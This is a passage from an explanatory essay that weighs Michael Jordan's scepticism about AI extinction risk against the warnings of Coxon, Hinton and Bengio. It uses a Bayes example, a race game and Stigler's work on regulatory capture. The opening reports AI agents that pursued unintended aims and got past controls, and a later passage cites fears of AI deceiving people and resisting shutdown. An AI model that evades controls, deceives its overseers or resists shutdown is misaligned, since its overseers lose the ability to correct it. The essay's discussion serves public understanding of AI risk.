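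The agents had aims that differed from those their developers intended, and they got past controls. This is evidence for the middle steps of the argument for extinction risk, but it does not show that AI is about to escape human control for good. The final step, in which people can no longer stop the machines, did not happen. OpenAI detected the behaviour, responded and published an account of it.

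### Who gains from the alarm

Jordan gave Cerf a harsh account of why people warn about AI. He said that many of the young people at AI companies are about 25, naive and not really engineers, and that they discuss grand ideas as people did in Parisian cafés in the 1920s. He said that resigning brings them attention and makes them feel virtuous, and that "they claim to be giving up money" but already have their stock options.

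That is mostly wrong about Coxon. He told Mills that Anthropic staff must stay for six months before they own their shares, and that he left after four. He still has shares in OpenAI, but publicly accusing the company of gambling with people's lives would be an odd way to protect them. He was also a pretraining researcher, which is about as close to building the models as a job can be. Jordan was right that the resignation attracted enormous attention, and Coxon may well have hoped it would, since someone who thinks everyone is in danger has good reason to want people to listen.

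Suppose, though, that Jordan were right about the motives. Bayes' rule shows how much difference that should make. Someone starts out thinking that there is a 10 percent chance the danger is real. They believe an insider would speak out 60 percent of the time if it were real, and 30 percent of the time if it weren't, because some people enjoy attention. After hearing a warning, they should raise their estimate to

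0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.18.

If they then decide that insiders would speak out 60 percent of the time in either case, the warning is no longer evidence and the estimate goes back to 10 percent, not to zero. Discrediting a witness removes only that witness's evidence, and the Hugging Face hack happened whatever Coxon's reasons were for resigning.

Jordan thinks company leaders have a different motive. Their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and would then have to explain their results to shareholders every three months. In his view, saying they were saving humanity would give them an excuse for missing a target. He also doubts their business model, because many firms would prefer to run Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. He told Cerf that this could become "an existential threat to these companies".

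This might explain some of what executives say, but it doesn't explain the warnings as a whole. Hubinger said that his employer has no plan for the problem it calls most serious, which is unlikely to reassure investors. Companies with dangerous products, such as cigarettes and asbestos, have more often gained by denying the danger. Hinton quit his job at Google before he began to warn the public. If Jordan is right that business will move to open-weight models, powerful AI will run in thousands of places, and nobody will be able to recall it or be sure that its safeguards are on.

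Jordan was equally dismissive of the calls to slow down, describing them as "theater". He said the leaders know they are going to keep going and would like total control over how governments regulate them. His view has some support, as paddo observes that Amodei agreed with Coxon and then published a plan to keep building.

Game theory offers another explanation. Suppose that two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and that the numbers show how good the result is for the company making the choice:

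| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| This company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. If a law took two points from any company that raced, each would do better to slow down. A company in this position would sincerely ask for a law while continuing to build. Mechanism design, Jordan's subject, is meant to solve such problems.

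An insincere company would behave the same way, so the better test is the kind of law it asks for. The economist George Stigler raised a suspicion like Jordan's in a 1971 paper, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The notes for Jordan's conversation with Schrepel refer to the paper. In November, after Jordan's interview with Cerf, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

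Anthropic would lose a great deal if officials used a government power to block training, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as pure theatre. The same proposal could still favour rich companies, as Stigler would have predicted, because they could afford outside tests and risk assessments more easily than new competitors could. Jordan does not object to regulation in general. In May he described how his model of data markets could help lawmakers choose a minimum level of privacy, and he raised the possibility of rules for near-monopolies such as Spotify. With a law against racing, the regulator's task would similarly be to write rules that work even if the companies are insincere.

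### What the talk does to young people

The harm to young people seems to bother Jordan most. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that people in their twenties want to build things that help their families and countries, but famous scientists tell them that AI will probably wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. He called this "so demoralizing". He worried more about the relationship between labour and capital than about a machine deciding to take over.

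He gave no figures, and it is hard to separate the effect of talk like Hinton's from other reasons for gloom, such as young programmers' trouble finding work. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in August 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other jobs since late 2022.

Research on climate change gives Jordan some indirect support. In 2021 *The Lancet Planetary Health* published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed, and over 45 percent said that their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. Frightening news about the future can evidently distress young people. But the survey couldn't separate the effect of how people talked about the climate from the effect of the climate itself, and few would conclude that scientists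 should have kept quiet.

There is better evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and others read about harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Because the experiments tested only what members of the public think after reading a few headlines, they don't show how years of such warnings affect what students choose to study or where governments and foundations spend their money.

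Jordan wants people in his field to talk more about the harm that careless products have already done. He said in May that Facebook had damaged many teenagers' mental health, and complained that computer scientists never discussed it. This is an argument for taking more care with new technology, and it resembles Coxon's more than Jordan seems to notice. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners eventually.

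Jordan was most dismissive when he described the idea of fusing many artificial brains into something with incalculable powers. "Whether it's even true or not," he said, "it's worth not even thinking about it." This would be good advice only if thinking about the idea could not lead to anything useful.

Jordan told Cerf that Bengio was "a little different" from Hinton because Bengio takes action and works directly on safety, though Jordan did not say which work he meant. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) describes Bengio's main project, Scientist AI. Most companies train models to achieve outcomes, such as completing a task or pleasing a user. Bengio wants to train a model that has no goals of its own and only makes honest predictions about the world, with probabilities attached. It could help scientists and check what more independent agents propose to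 do.

The design has much in common with what Jordan has asked for since 2014. It reports its uncertainty, it does not act by itself, and it would be one part of a larger system. But Bengio arrived at it because he feared that superhuman machines would deceive people and resist being switched off. He told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had wondered whether his children would have a future. Since then he has become more optimistic "by a big margin", because he now thinks the problem has a technical solution. His nonprofit, LawZero, gets some of its money from organisations that fund work on existential risk.
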